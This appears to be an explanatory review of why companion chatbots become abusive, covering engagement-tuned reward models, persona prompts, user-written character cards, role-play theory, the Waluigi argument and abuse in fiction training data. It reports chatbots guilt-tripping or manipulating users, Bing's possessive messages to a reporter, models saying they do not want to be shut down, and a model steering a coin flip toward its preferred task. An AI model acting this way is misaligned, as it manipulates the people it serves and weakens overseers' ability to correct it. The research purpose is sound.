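# What makes companion chatbots abusive: training text, engagement tuning, persona prompts and user-written characters

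## How a companion chatbot is built, and what would show a cause

A companion chatbot is one that a company offers for friendship, romance or role-play rather than mainly for tasks. On Replika, each user sets up a partner and chooses its looks and personality. On Character.AI, Chai and Meta's AI Studio, users write characters that other users can chat with. All of these products run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

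Abusive behavior here means treating the user in ways that would count as abuse from a human partner, such as possessiveness, guilt-tripping, threats, insults or sexual coercion. The definition depends on the messages rather than the motive, since a program can write a jealous message without feeling jealous. Fiction is harder to classify, because a user who picks a jealous character has in some sense asked for jealousy. Those messages still count, because a real person reads them.

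### The layers behind one reply

In an invented exchange, a user types that it is late and they will be back tomorrow. The companion answers, "You're leaving again? I knew you'd abandon me." At least seven layers of the product shaped that answer, and any of them could have caused it.

The lowest layer of a companion chatbot is the base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. Whoever trained it controls it, and that is often not the company whose name is on the app. Replika's help page *How does Replika work* describes a mix of the company's own models, third-party models and scripted dialogue. Character.AI built its own family of models, Kaiju, and later shifted toward open-source ones, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. A base model could write the invented message simply because novels and forum posts contain many partners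 who react to a departure this way, which makes it the likely next line in a certain kind of scene.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text, usually chosen by the companion company. Replika did this on a very small scale for an older version of its product. According to its undated post *Creating a safe Replika experience*, staff annotated several hundred sample answers on subjects such as racism and abuse and trained the model on them, partly so that it would "stand up for itself more". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger effort at Meta, for the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from its Llama 3.1 model and fine-tuned it on selected replies from staff and user chats, mixed with safety data and examples for skills such as image generation. If a company fine-tuned a model on role-play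 text (fiction, or logged chats written in character) full of clingy lovers, the goodbye message would become more likely, perhaps without anyone having read the relevant lines.

A reward model is a second model that scores replies by how much users or annotators are likely to enjoy them or carry on after them. Meta's main one learned from pairs of replies in which an annotator had preferred one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ in conversation $x$, training pushes down the loss

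$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred reply, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply outscores the other. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those two predictions to help select replies for fine-tuning. The company controls this layer, although annotators and users supply the judgments. Here the invented message has a less obvious route. A user who feels guilty may stay to apologize. If enough users did, a model that predicts continued chatting would score guilt highly, and tuning on that score would spread it, though nobody at the company had written such a line or wanted one.

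The base model, fine-tuning and reward model shape the chatbot before the user opens the app. The persona prompt, which is sent with every message, contains the developer's hidden instructions about whom the model should play and how. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, prints a harmless one in full. It describes a warm, witty companion that is open about being an AI, and it forbids any hint of earlier calls, even phrases like "welcome back". Under that prompt, the companion would break a rule by saying the user was leaving "again", unless the user had tried to leave earlier in the same call. A prompt for a lover who cannot bear to be alone would encourage such remarks.

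The character card comes next. It contains the name, description, greeting and sample dialogue that a user writes to define a character. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who submit models to Chai, lists a name, a persona and an example conversation, and counts about 5 million user-made characters. (The guide calls the persona field "memory", but it doesn't store past chats.) Replika users write a backstory and set personality traits, according to Vodafone's page on the app. Whoever writes the card controls this part of the chatbot, and on the character platforms that is often a stranger to the person chatting. Knox and colleagues point to a Character.AI character named "possessive boyfriend". A card like that would largely explain the invented message.

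The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including the persona prompt, the card and the earlier turns of the chat. According to Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计* (roughly, "Prompt design at Character.AI"), it includes the type of chat, the character, facts about the user, memories the user has pinned, the persona the user has adopted, the whole conversation, and any experiments the company is running. Memory consists of notes or summaries from earlier chats that the product puts back into the context. In the system that Fang, Xu and colleagues built for the vendor ZifaCorp (*ZifaMem*, 2026), these are session summaries, records of particular episodes and a running profile of the user. The company decides what to store and retrieve, but the user supplies much of the raw text and, on Replika, can edit or delete stored facts. The word "again" might come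 from a stored note that the user left abruptly last week, or the companion might have sulked at an earlier goodbye in the same chat and the model kept up the tone. The model may also have made up the history.

The last part is the output filter, which the company controls and which can block or replace a reply before the user reads it. Replika's older system sorted messages into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. None of those classes fits guilt or possessiveness, so the invented message would probably have passed as safe or romantic. A different filter would have stopped it, so the filter can be one cause of what the user reads, even though it did not write the message.

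### The test for a cause

Each of these stories is plausible, and plausibility is cheap. The test in what follows is stricter: a layer is a cause if changing it, while holding the rest fixed, changes the behavior. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a user who asks for a different reply to the same message (a reroll) may get a kind one. The comparison therefore has to be between rates over many replies:

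$$\Delta = P(\text{abusive} \mid L=b,\ R=r) - P(\text{abusive} \mid L=a,\ R=r)$$

Here $L$ is the layer that an experimenter changes from $a$ to $b$, and $R$ is everything else, which stays at $r$. If $\Delta$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the layer is a cause under those conditions. A screenshot, however abusive the chat it shows, is one observation for estimating one of the two probabilities. A leaked prompt shows what $L$ was but doesn't reveal either probability.

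Companies routinely make comparisons of this form with A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversation openings from the latest model's traffic and one on openings from older versions. Their measure of how deeply people engaged was 10.6% higher for the model trained on recent openings. Only the openings differed, so the increase can be attributed to them. When a later version began to send pictures unprompted, their measure of how many users engaged rose by 2.1%, but the same release included other improvements, so we can't attribute all of the increase to the pictures.

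Researchers have also tested single layers of a chatbot outside a live product. Fang and colleagues replaced the full raw chat history with structured memory on four language models, and pooled scores for emotional intelligence rose by 11.4% (95% confidence interval 6.3% to 17.1%), though a language model did the scoring and a vendor ran the test. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers raised or lowered a model's relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity. People's attachment peaked at a moderate setting. These experiments are designed in a way that can show a cause, but they measured engagement, judged emotional skill and attachment, and did not count guilt trips.

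Outsiders can seldom do the same with a commercial companion. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) went about as far as an outside study can. It used a language model to play users with set personalities and problems. A second program scored each draft message for fit and sent weak ones back for rewriting, and 1,674 messages went to the Replika app. This method lets researchers vary the user, but Replika's replies still depend on all of its inner layers at once. The researchers cannot swap the reward model or blank the persona prompt to see what changes.

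The product also changes while people study it. Chai deploys more than 100 models a week and has cut its A/B tests from weeks to hours, according to Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering. Character.AI puts running experiments into its prompts, so two testers who type the same words on the same afternoon may be talking to different versions of the chatbot. An outsider can compare two versions of a character card but can't change the layers the company controls. Fine-tuning an open model is another option, though the result may behave quite differently from the model in the app. Nie and colleagues, writing from inside the industry, call the development of conversational models "largely opaque".

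Even when a tester has full access, the harm may come from several causes acting together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot with a neutral character card and an ordinary reward model gives a guilt-inducing goodbye 1% of the time. A jealous card alone raises that to 5%, and a reward model tuned for long chats alone raises it to 4%. If both together give 8%, the effects simply add up. If both together give 40%, most of the harm comes from the combination. It could also happen that each change alone leaves the rate at 1%, but the two together raise it to 30%. A tester who always started from the neutral product and changed one layer at a time would then find both changes harmless.

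Holding the rest fixed is even harder in long chats, because one changed reply alters what the user says next and therefore the context for every later reply. An experimenter can freeze the history and compare only the next message, but this misses slow escalation. If the experimenter lets the chats run instead, the measured effect includes everything that resulted from the first change. At Meta, a changed reply can also affect the next model, because selected user chats become training material for it.

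### The "Harmful Traits" framework

Knox and colleagues give the most systematic list of possible causes, but their article proposes causal links without testing them. They collected worrying traits of AI companions from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and discussed four at length and another fourteen briefly. They also drew a graph with arrows from common causes to traits and from traits to harms. They define a harm as something that leaves a person worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one.

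The trait closest to the invented message is what they call high attachment anxiety, which includes excessive neediness, manipulation when the user spends time with others, and hostility when the user is unavailable. Their best-known example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 insisted to the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was in love with it. They also cite Replika users' accounts of possessive companions and a study that found companions commonly respond to a goodbye with guilt appeals. Microsoft offered the Bing chatbot for search, so this kind of talk does not require a product built for romance.

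The framework has eight common causes, and the discussion of attachment anxiety draws on all of them. The right-hand column below matches each suspected cause to the place where an experimenter could intervene, and is not part of the framework.

| Suspected cause | Proposed route to a jealous or needy companion | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that expresses the trait | Jealousy in online forums and dramatic fiction | Base model, fine-tuning |
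| Misaligned optimization objectives | Tuning for engagement favors manipulative tactics | Reward model |
| Designing for believability | Jealousy and need suggest real emotions | Persona prompt, fine-tuning |
| Designing to maximize first-order user agency | Users get the insecure or controlling characters they choose | Character card |
| Digital nature of the companion | It is always available and can monitor the user | Access limits, notifications, memory |
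| Commercial incentives | Engagement takes priority over well-being | Company targets, which affect several layers |
| Short product-design cycles | Too little testing of how attachment develops | Testing before release |
| Lack of established norms | Little pressure to build safeguards | Outside rules, output filter |

"First-order agency" means giving people what they want now, as opposed to what they want to want. The article's example is handing a cigarette to a smoker who hopes to quit. A user who enjoys a controlling character but would rather not enjoy it is in the same position as the smoker.

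Knox and colleagues also suggest an alternative, in which a responsibly designed companion might answer a goodbye with "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." The contrast is a good target for an experiment because raters can tell the two kinds of reply apart and count them.

The graph is a useful guide to where to look, but it cannot rank the eight possible causes, because each has an arrow to this trait and no arrow shows the size of the effect. It also mostly leaves out arrows between causes. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that commercial incentives could shorten design cycles, and the graph would be hard to adapt to a case such as a jealous character card that turns nasty only under an engagement-tuned model. The examples establish that the behavior occurs, but not that changing a cause would change it. Knox and colleagues describe every link, from cause to trait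 and from trait to harm, as a hypothesis for later work, including randomized trials.

A few months later, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) noted that research on attachment and AI had looked only at how people attach to machines, and that no published work had examined whether training creates attachment-like patterns in how a model treats users. The paper proposes a possible cause in training on human feedback, which rewards a model both for pleasing the user and for treating the user as a possible adversary. It argues that this conflict can make a model alternate between compliance and defensive aggression.

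## Why a language model plays the character it is given: theory and tests

Persona prompts, character cards and earlier turns of a chat all reach a language model in the same form, as text for it to continue. The model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token joins the context for the next. For a reply made of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$, the probability of the whole reply is

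$$P(\text{reply}\mid\text{context})=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(w_i\mid\text{context},w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

To predict human writing well, a model has to pick up on who is talking, even though this formula has no term for a character. The reply to "I'm going out with friends tonight" differs between a forum post about a supportive husband and a thriller about a stalker, and a sentence of description or a few lines of dialogue are usually enough to show which it is. A character card about a man who can't stand sharing his girlfriend works the same way, by making some continuations much more likely.

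### Guessing who is speaking

We can treat the speaker as unknown and average over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{reply}\mid\text{context})=\sum_c P(c\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{reply}\mid c,\text{context})$$

Here $c$ ranges over kinds of speaker. The formula only describes how the network's output should behave if it predicts well, so the network need not contain a list of these kinds. Each new line of the chat changes the first factor by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of one kind of speaker over another by how many times more likely that line is under the first than under the second.

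As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the context so far leaves a 10% chance that the speaker is a possessive lover and a 90% chance that he is a kind one. Each jealous line is twice as likely to come from the possessive one. After four such lines,

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 2^4=\frac{16}{9},\qquad P(\text{possessive})=\frac{16}{16+9}=64\%$$

The steps along the way are 18%, 31% and 47%.

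How far this changes the next reply depends on how differently the two men talk. If the possessive one is jealous in 20% of his lines and the kind one in 10%, four jealous lines raise the chance that the next line is jealous only from 11% to about 16%. If the figures are 60% and 5%, a single jealous line raises the probability that the character is the possessive lover from 10% to 57%, and the chance of another jealous line from 10.5% to 36%. So one unmistakable line in a card's sample dialogue can change the next reply more than four ambiguous ones. Ordinary lines are weak evidence of the kind lover when both men speak that way most of the time. With the 20% and 10% figures, it takes about six ordinary lines to cancel one jealous line.

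It also matters who wrote the jealous lines. Suppose the model drew each line from its own probabilities, again with the 20% and 10% figures. The next line has an 11% chance of being jealous, which would raise the probability of the possessive lover from 10% to 18%. Otherwise, the probability would fall to about 9%. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 10%. Individual chats can become more or less jealous, but if a model predicts perfectly and writes every line, its chats don't become more jealous on average. An average drift must come from the card, a user who reacts to jealousy, tuning, or errors in the model's predictions.

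In real chats, a man who has just been jealous will probably stay jealous for a few lines whichever character he is, so four jealous lines in a row count for less than $2^4$.

### Role-play, simulators and personas

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of this account. It describes two steps that turn a base model into a chatbot. A developer first embeds the model in a program that alternates between the user's text and the model's. The developer then adds a hidden prompt before the conversation, with a preamble that sets the scene and a few lines of sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is whatever a person who fits the preamble would say, so the chatbot plays that person.

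The hidden prompt is short, though, and the chat keeps growing. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation can extend or overwrite the original description, so a user may lead the chatbot into a quite different role without meaning to. These roles come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training text. One example is the love triangle, a plot so common that a suitable prompt will get a chatbot to play the rejected lover. This would explain much about Bing's declaration of love to a married reporter, although they don't test this explanation on that chat.

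They also warn against picturing the model as an actor who has studied one part in advance. In a game of 20 questions, a chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object hasn't picked one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. They describe the model as holding many possible characters in "superposition", meaning a spread of probability over all the characters that fit the text so far. Users can test a companion chatbot the same way if it has a reroll button. The context has settled which character is speaking if twenty rerolls of the same goodbye all give a sulk, but not if they give a mix of sulks, jokes and good-night kisses.

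This account draws on *Simulators*, an essay that a writer using the name Janus posted online in 2022. *Simulators* distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear when it runs. Janus's main analogy is to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, although the exam measures only the student's knowledge. Similarly, a cruel chat is evidence about a model in a particular context, and the same model might not produce cruelty in a different one. Janus also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals. On this view, a base model would write either a possessive lover or the woman trying to leave him, without favoring either.

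Shanahan and colleagues take little comfort from this. They argue that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. The same reasoning applies to threats made by a companion chatbot.

Both works are about base models, which companion companies mostly don't sell, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how later training affects their metaphor. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, try to fill this gap in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that training on ordinary text teaches a model to simulate a huge range of people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, later training (post-training) then selects and refines one of these, a character they call the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

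On this account, each training example gives the model further evidence about which character is speaking. Training it to give reply $y$ to message $x$ therefore shifts it toward the sort of character who would answer $x$ with $y$. This predicts that a company that rewards a companion chatbot for clingy goodbyes will also make it behave in other ways like a person who says such things, possibly including how that person behaves when refused.

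The behavioral evidence is suggestive. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about rogue AI. Companies seem to have little reason to train for either response. Stronger evidence comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on internal features (patterns of activity) that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text. When researchers strengthened those features while the model was speaking as the Assistant, it became sarcastic or secretive too. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

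They also describe work by Lu and colleagues from 2025, who found a direction in the network's activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model is. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activity the other way makes models seem to forget that they are AI systems. The same direction exists in the base models, before any Assistant training, which is what we'd expect if post-training picks out a character that was already available. (Emotional conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant's end.)

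Marks and colleagues speculate that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a crude mechanism that changes persona until one holds the user's attention. A companion chatbot could then act as a jealous lover because jealousy keeps people typing, even if nobody had instructed it to be jealous and no persona had engagement as its goal. They report no experiment on this. If it happens, examining the persona prompt would not reveal the cause.

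### The Waluigi argument

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay from March 2023, argues that a company's attempt to get a kind character by describing one can backfire. It claims that training a model toward a desirable trait makes the exact opposite trait easier to bring out. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the nasty counterpart of the good-natured Luigi.

The essay gives three reasons, which it treats as versions of one idea. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a rule against jealousy makes jealousy a more likely topic. Specifying a character also takes a lot of information, but then reversing one of its traits takes very little. And stories often pair a hero with a villain who is the hero's opposite, so a reader who has met the hero expects the villain.

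The essay then makes a bolder conjecture, that long chats will tend to end with the model playing the villain. A villain can pretend to be nice for a while, so nice lines never rule him out. But one vicious line permanently rules out a truly nice character, who would never say it. The model can therefore start playing the villain at any moment and has no way back.

The last step of that argument doesn't follow, as a commenter on the essay showed with a simple example. The good character always says A, the villain says A or B with equal chance, and the two characters are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the good character, so the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%, however long the chat runs.

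Other commenters replied that a model reads only a limited stretch of text, so old evidence of goodness drops out. If the stretch is 10 lines long, the villain's probability can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so he will eventually say B. This rescues the conjecture in principle, but the wait depends heavily on the villain. Once the 10-line stretch is full of A's, the first B takes about 2,000 more lines on average. With a 20-line stretch, it takes about two million. But if the villain is a better liar who slips only once in 100 lines, 20 good lines lower his probability only from 50% to 45%. He would typically slip within a few hundred lines, and some companion users write that much in a week. The essay's writer conceded in the comments that the switch isn't inevitable, and that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly.

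The essay's evidence is thin. It relies partly on a collection of chats in which Bing turned rude and never became polite again. But people share chats that went badly, and may well stop once they have their screenshot, so the collection would look one-sided even if Bing often recovered. The other main evidence is a set of experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models and models with more training on human feedback more often said they didn't want to be shut down, among other worrying things. This shows that such training can have unwanted effects, but not that training a model to have a trait brings out the opposite trait, because wanting to stay switched on isn't the opposite of being helpful or polite.

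There is a further doubt in the case of companions. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a response from September 2023, argues that training a model toward a simple trait won't make the opposite trait easier to call up if both are already in the training text. Jealousy and devotion surely both qualify, so a base model can produce a jealous character without any training toward kindness.

A proper test would train two copies of a model, one toward kindness and one on neutral text of the same length, then count how many jealous lines it takes to make each one act jealous. The essay's evidence makes no such comparison. The smaller claim, that a ban can suggest the thing it bans, is easy to check. A tester could delete the ban on "welcome back" from the spoken companion's prompt, run the same calls, and count how often the phrase appears. Until someone runs a similar test with jealousy, the Waluigi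 effect is an interesting guess about companions that does little to explain any particular abusive chat.

### Changing only the persona

The more basic claim, that a persona changes what a model writes, is much easier to test because an experimenter can change a few words of the prompt and leave the rest unchanged. In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on the toxicity of a model's text under assigned personas. A much more recent experiment covers companions and race.

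In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 300 personas to each of three models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and two with publicly available weights, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. Each prompt described the persona's income level, race, gender and age in a sentence or two, without asking for any stereotyped trait. The models then answered two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. One measures aggression on a scale from 29 to 145, with items such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me". The other measures submissive behavior on a scale from 16 to 80. Each model answered each questionnaire three times per persona, for a total of 5,400 completed questionnaires.

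The table gives the difference in points between each male persona and a White man of the same income and age. A dash marks a difference too small to tell from chance.

| Persona | Aggression, GPT-5-nano | Aggression, Ministral | Aggression, Qwen | Submissiveness, GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness, Ministral | Submissiveness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian man | −10.3 | +9.2 | – | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
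| Black man | – | +21.3 | +7.7 | – | +3.4 | – |
| Hispanic man | – | +24.6 | +9.5 | – | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous man | – | +32.5 | +10.3 | – | +7.2 | +3.3 |

So one word in the prompt can change a persona's aggression score by more than 30 points on one model and have no detectable effect on another. For Asian men, the difference has opposite signs on GPT-5-nano and Ministral. The large gaps on Ministral come mostly from its unusually mild White persona, which has an average predicted aggression score of 76, compared with 97 on GPT-5-nano and 94 on Qwen. The Indigenous persona's averages are within 5 points of each other across the three models.

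Gender and income also affected the scores. Female personas scored as less aggressive and more submissive than male ones on all three models. Lower-income personas scored higher than middle-income ones on both aggression (by 8 to 13 points) and submissiveness. Wang and colleagues interpret this seemingly contradictory result as a general picture of low status. GPT-5-nano showed almost no racial differences in aggression but large income and gender differences, and the researchers suggest that its developer may have targeted racial bias in particular.

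This is enough to show that the persona text affects the scores. Qwen's answers were noisy, and only about a third of the variation in its aggression scores came from differences between personas. But the pattern of race effects held when the researchers analyzed each of the three runs separately.

However, these differences are in how the personas described themselves. A persona can rate itself as argumentative without having argued with or threatened a user. Another part of the study suggests the gap between self-description and behavior may be wide. For a later round of interviews, the researchers built a companion on GPT-5-nano and at first had people role-play everyday scenes with it, such as meeting at a party. Those chats were mundane and race made little difference to them, so the team switched to questions adapted from the questionnaires. GPT-5-nano had the smallest racial differences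 in aggression of the three models, so this isn't a fair test of the other two. Still, I wouldn't use a 30-point difference on a questionnaire to predict how a companion treats people.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the link between Asian personas and submissiveness probably comes from the original training text, because it appears in models from three different developers. This is plausible and fits the role-play account, but it isn't established, since the developers' later training could share the same bias. Giving the questionnaires to the base versions of the open models would help settle the question.

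### Mimic or stable character

A serious objection to this account is that companies don't ship base models, and later training may give a model a default character stable enough that "mimic" is the wrong word for it. Such a model would bring its own dispositions to any character a user or company gave it.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give the model a dice problem, a kind of task it tends to prefer. If it lands tails, the user will ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the *user's* message rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with other tasks, it systematically favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred,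 which imitation of human writing alone would not explain. The base model usually stayed near 50%.

Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, often tied to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. These are a small minority of features, under 1% in one study. Outside a chat format, a post-trained model can still continue text as it did before post-training. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues conclude that post-trained models are not purely predictive, but that several explanations remain open. One possibility is that the Assistant's traits simply carry over into everything the model writes.

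The default Assistant character is probably more stable in some companies' models than in others. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a commentary on the persona selection model, claims that the major labs other than Anthropic put almost no effort into making their Assistant a coherent character. Tuning a model for romance may also remove much of its Assistant character.

The two views differ most clearly in what they predict for a companion as evidence for a nasty character accumulates. If post-training only makes the possessive lover very unlikely at the start, enough jealous lines should still lead the model to play him. Even if his initial probability were one in a million, twenty lines that each doubled the odds would raise it to about 51%. A tuned model would then need more jealous lines than its base version, but would end up just as jealous. If there is a stable character underneath the persona,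 the tuned model's rate of jealous replies should level off well below the base model's, however many lines the experimenter adds.

Another test is to stop adding jealous lines and see whether the replies stay jealous. A mimic's replies should stay jealous until something in the context prompts a change, whereas a model with a stable default should return to kindness without prompting. The coin test can also be adapted to companion chatbots by having the model write the user's next message after a threat. A mimic would write what people in such scenes write, including apologies and promises to stay. A model with a stable dislike of the threat might have the user log off more often than the base model does. All three tests need a base model and a tuned model from the same family, and many open models come in both forms.

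## What is in the fiction and role-play text used for training

Language models may get their characters from their training text. Companies seldom let outsiders examine that text, but some collections of novels, fan fiction and role-play chats are public, and researchers and users have searched several of them to see what characters they contain.

### Why developers choose fiction

Chai is unusual in having said what it trained on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot that Chai built on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They found that fine-tuning on standard conversation data led to bland replies, while novels and other literature led to more captivating ones, so they used the literature. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to say how big the difference was or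 who judged it.

The finding is still plausible, given the limits of other conversation data. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023), a paper on a collection of role-play chats, reviews the alternatives. One well-known dataset covers mundane daily topics and gives the speakers no personas. Exchanges from Reddit and film subtitles are mostly short and casual, and film dialogue often makes little sense without the picture. None of this teaches a model to describe a fictional setting or sustain a lovers' quarrel over dozens of messages.

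Chai used lit-6B, a model made by an outside developer. According to PromptLayer's *lit-6B*, a summary of the model, it was fine-tuned on 2 gigabytes of light novels (a Japanese form of popular fiction), erotica and annotated literature. Its base model, GPT-J, was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes thousands of self-published novels.

### Self-published novels

Those novels come from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. In 2014, academic researchers downloaded about 11,000 free books from it to train a system that matched films with the books they were based on. The collection, BookCorpus, had almost no documentation, but Google later used it to help train BERT, and OpenAI used it to help train its early GPT models. Bandy and Vincent (2021) later obtained the files and examined them in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning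 Research*.

Romance novels made up 26.1% of the files in BookCorpus, and another 600 files were in a folder for vampires. Romance made up only 16.0% of the 411,826 books found listed on Smashwords in 2021, and 18.0% of BookCorpusOpen, the newer version of BookCorpus that went into the Pile. These shares are approximate, because BookCorpus has only 7,185 different books among its 11,038 files, and the 2021 listing leaves out adult erotica by default.

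Bandy and Vincent also searched BookCorpus for words on a common list of obscenities. About 984,000 of its 74 million sentences (1.3%) contained one. Some were harmless swearing, and others were pornographic dialogue or slurs. This kind of search is of little use for finding possessive or guilt-inducing lines, such as "I knew you'd abandon me", because they may contain no obscenities.

One book they describe is a romance about a policeman and a girl from a coffee shop, tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on its Smashwords page. They argue that a model trained on many such books could reproduce harmful gender stereotypes, but they note that this is a single example and that nobody has measured how common such books are in the collection.

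Two familiar romance plots matter more for companion chatbots than explicit sex does. In one, the hero glowers when the heroine dances with someone else, and she takes his jealousy as proof of love. In the other, he treats her refusal as an obstacle and keeps pursuing her, and by the end she is glad he did. Many love stories use neither plot, and Bandy and Vincent did not count how many use either one.

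Even so, there is reason to expect the second plot to be common. Many people accept a refusal in life, but a suitor who does so in fiction usually drops out of the book. Much of the text that follows a refusal is therefore about suitors who kept trying, and a model that learns what tends to come after "no" will learn it from that text.

### Counting abuse in fan fiction

Fan fiction is easier to count because its writers label it. Archive of Our Own, the best-known archive, asks authors to use four standard warnings where they apply: graphic violence, major character death, rape, and sex involving under-18s. Authors can also add their own tags, and volunteers link tags that mean the same thing.

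*Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, 2023) describes a download of nearly every public work that appeared on the archive between 2008 and 2021. The download contained 7.9 million works and 58 billion words, about 59 times the length of BookCorpus. The researchers used it to study warnings, matching the writers' tags to 36 kinds of warning. Their download shows that a university team could copy the archive, but not that any companion company has trained on it.

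*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) counted these warnings in 306,111 of the works. A work can have several warnings.

| Warning | Works | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 174,391 | 57.0% |
| Violence | 42,084 | 13.7% |
| Sexual abuse | 35,005 | 11.4% |
| Abuse | 32,111 | 10.5% |
| Abusive language | 18,708 | 6.1% |
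| Child abuse | 11,449 | 3.7% |
| Kidnapping | 7,561 | 2.5% |

These rates describe the sampled works, not the whole archive. The works came from a set that Wiegmann and colleagues built to be rich in warnings, and Kovacs and colleagues dropped works that few identifiable readers had liked.

We can roughly correct the sample's rates in two ways. The first uses the 3.1 million of the archive's 7.9 million works that have a warning of some kind. If abuse is as common among those as in the sample, and the remaining works contain none, about 4% of the archive has the abuse warning and 4.5% has the sexual abuse warning. The second compares rates of violence. *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022) reports the archive's own graphic-violence warning on 571,525 of 7,866,512 works, or 7.3%. The sample's rate for violence is 13.7%, nearly twice as high. If the sample overstates abuse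 by the same factor, the archive-wide rates are about 5.5% for abuse and 6% for sexual abuse. The two violence labels don't match exactly, so this is only a check on the order of magnitude.

Both methods suggest that roughly one work in twenty has the abuse warning and about as many have the sexual abuse warning, with an unknown overlap. The true share of stories containing abuse is probably higher, because writers can opt out of the standard warnings, as Wolska and colleagues point out, and 4.7 million works have no warning that the researchers could identify.

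One in twenty would be close to 400,000 works. At average length, they would contain about 2.9 billion words, three times as many as BookCorpus. But most of those words will not describe abuse, because a warning covers a whole work and the scenes that prompted it may take up only a few pages.

A later study suggests how sparse such scenes are. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) used lists of alarming words to select 4,135 five-sentence passages from the fan fiction. Three people then judged whether each passage needed a particular warning, such as death, kidnapping or misogyny. Even among these passages, 54% got no votes for the warning and only 23% got a majority. The judges also disagreed a lot. None of the eight warnings tested was for abuse within a relationship, so we don't know how that would compare.

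The abuse label is also broad. Wiegmann and colleagues include under it a tag for an abusive John Winchester, the father of the two heroes in the television series *Supernatural*. The label covers stories about surviving a cruel father as well as stories about a cruel boyfriend, and it doesn't distinguish stories that condemn abuse from those that present it as exciting.

A bigger problem for companion chatbots is that none of the 36 labels is named for jealousy, possessiveness, guilt-tripping or stalking. On the archive, "jealousy" is an ordinary tag, which Wolska and colleagues list alongside "fluff" and "slow burn". Films are better catalogued. Kovacs and colleagues also used a website where volunteers vote on questions about what happens in films. By a clear majority, voters had marked 2,734 of 32,604 films (8%) as including stalking and 2,009 (6%) as including gaslighting, which means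 making someone doubt their own memory or sanity. These figures are minimums, because nobody had voted on almost four-fifths of the film-and-question pairs.

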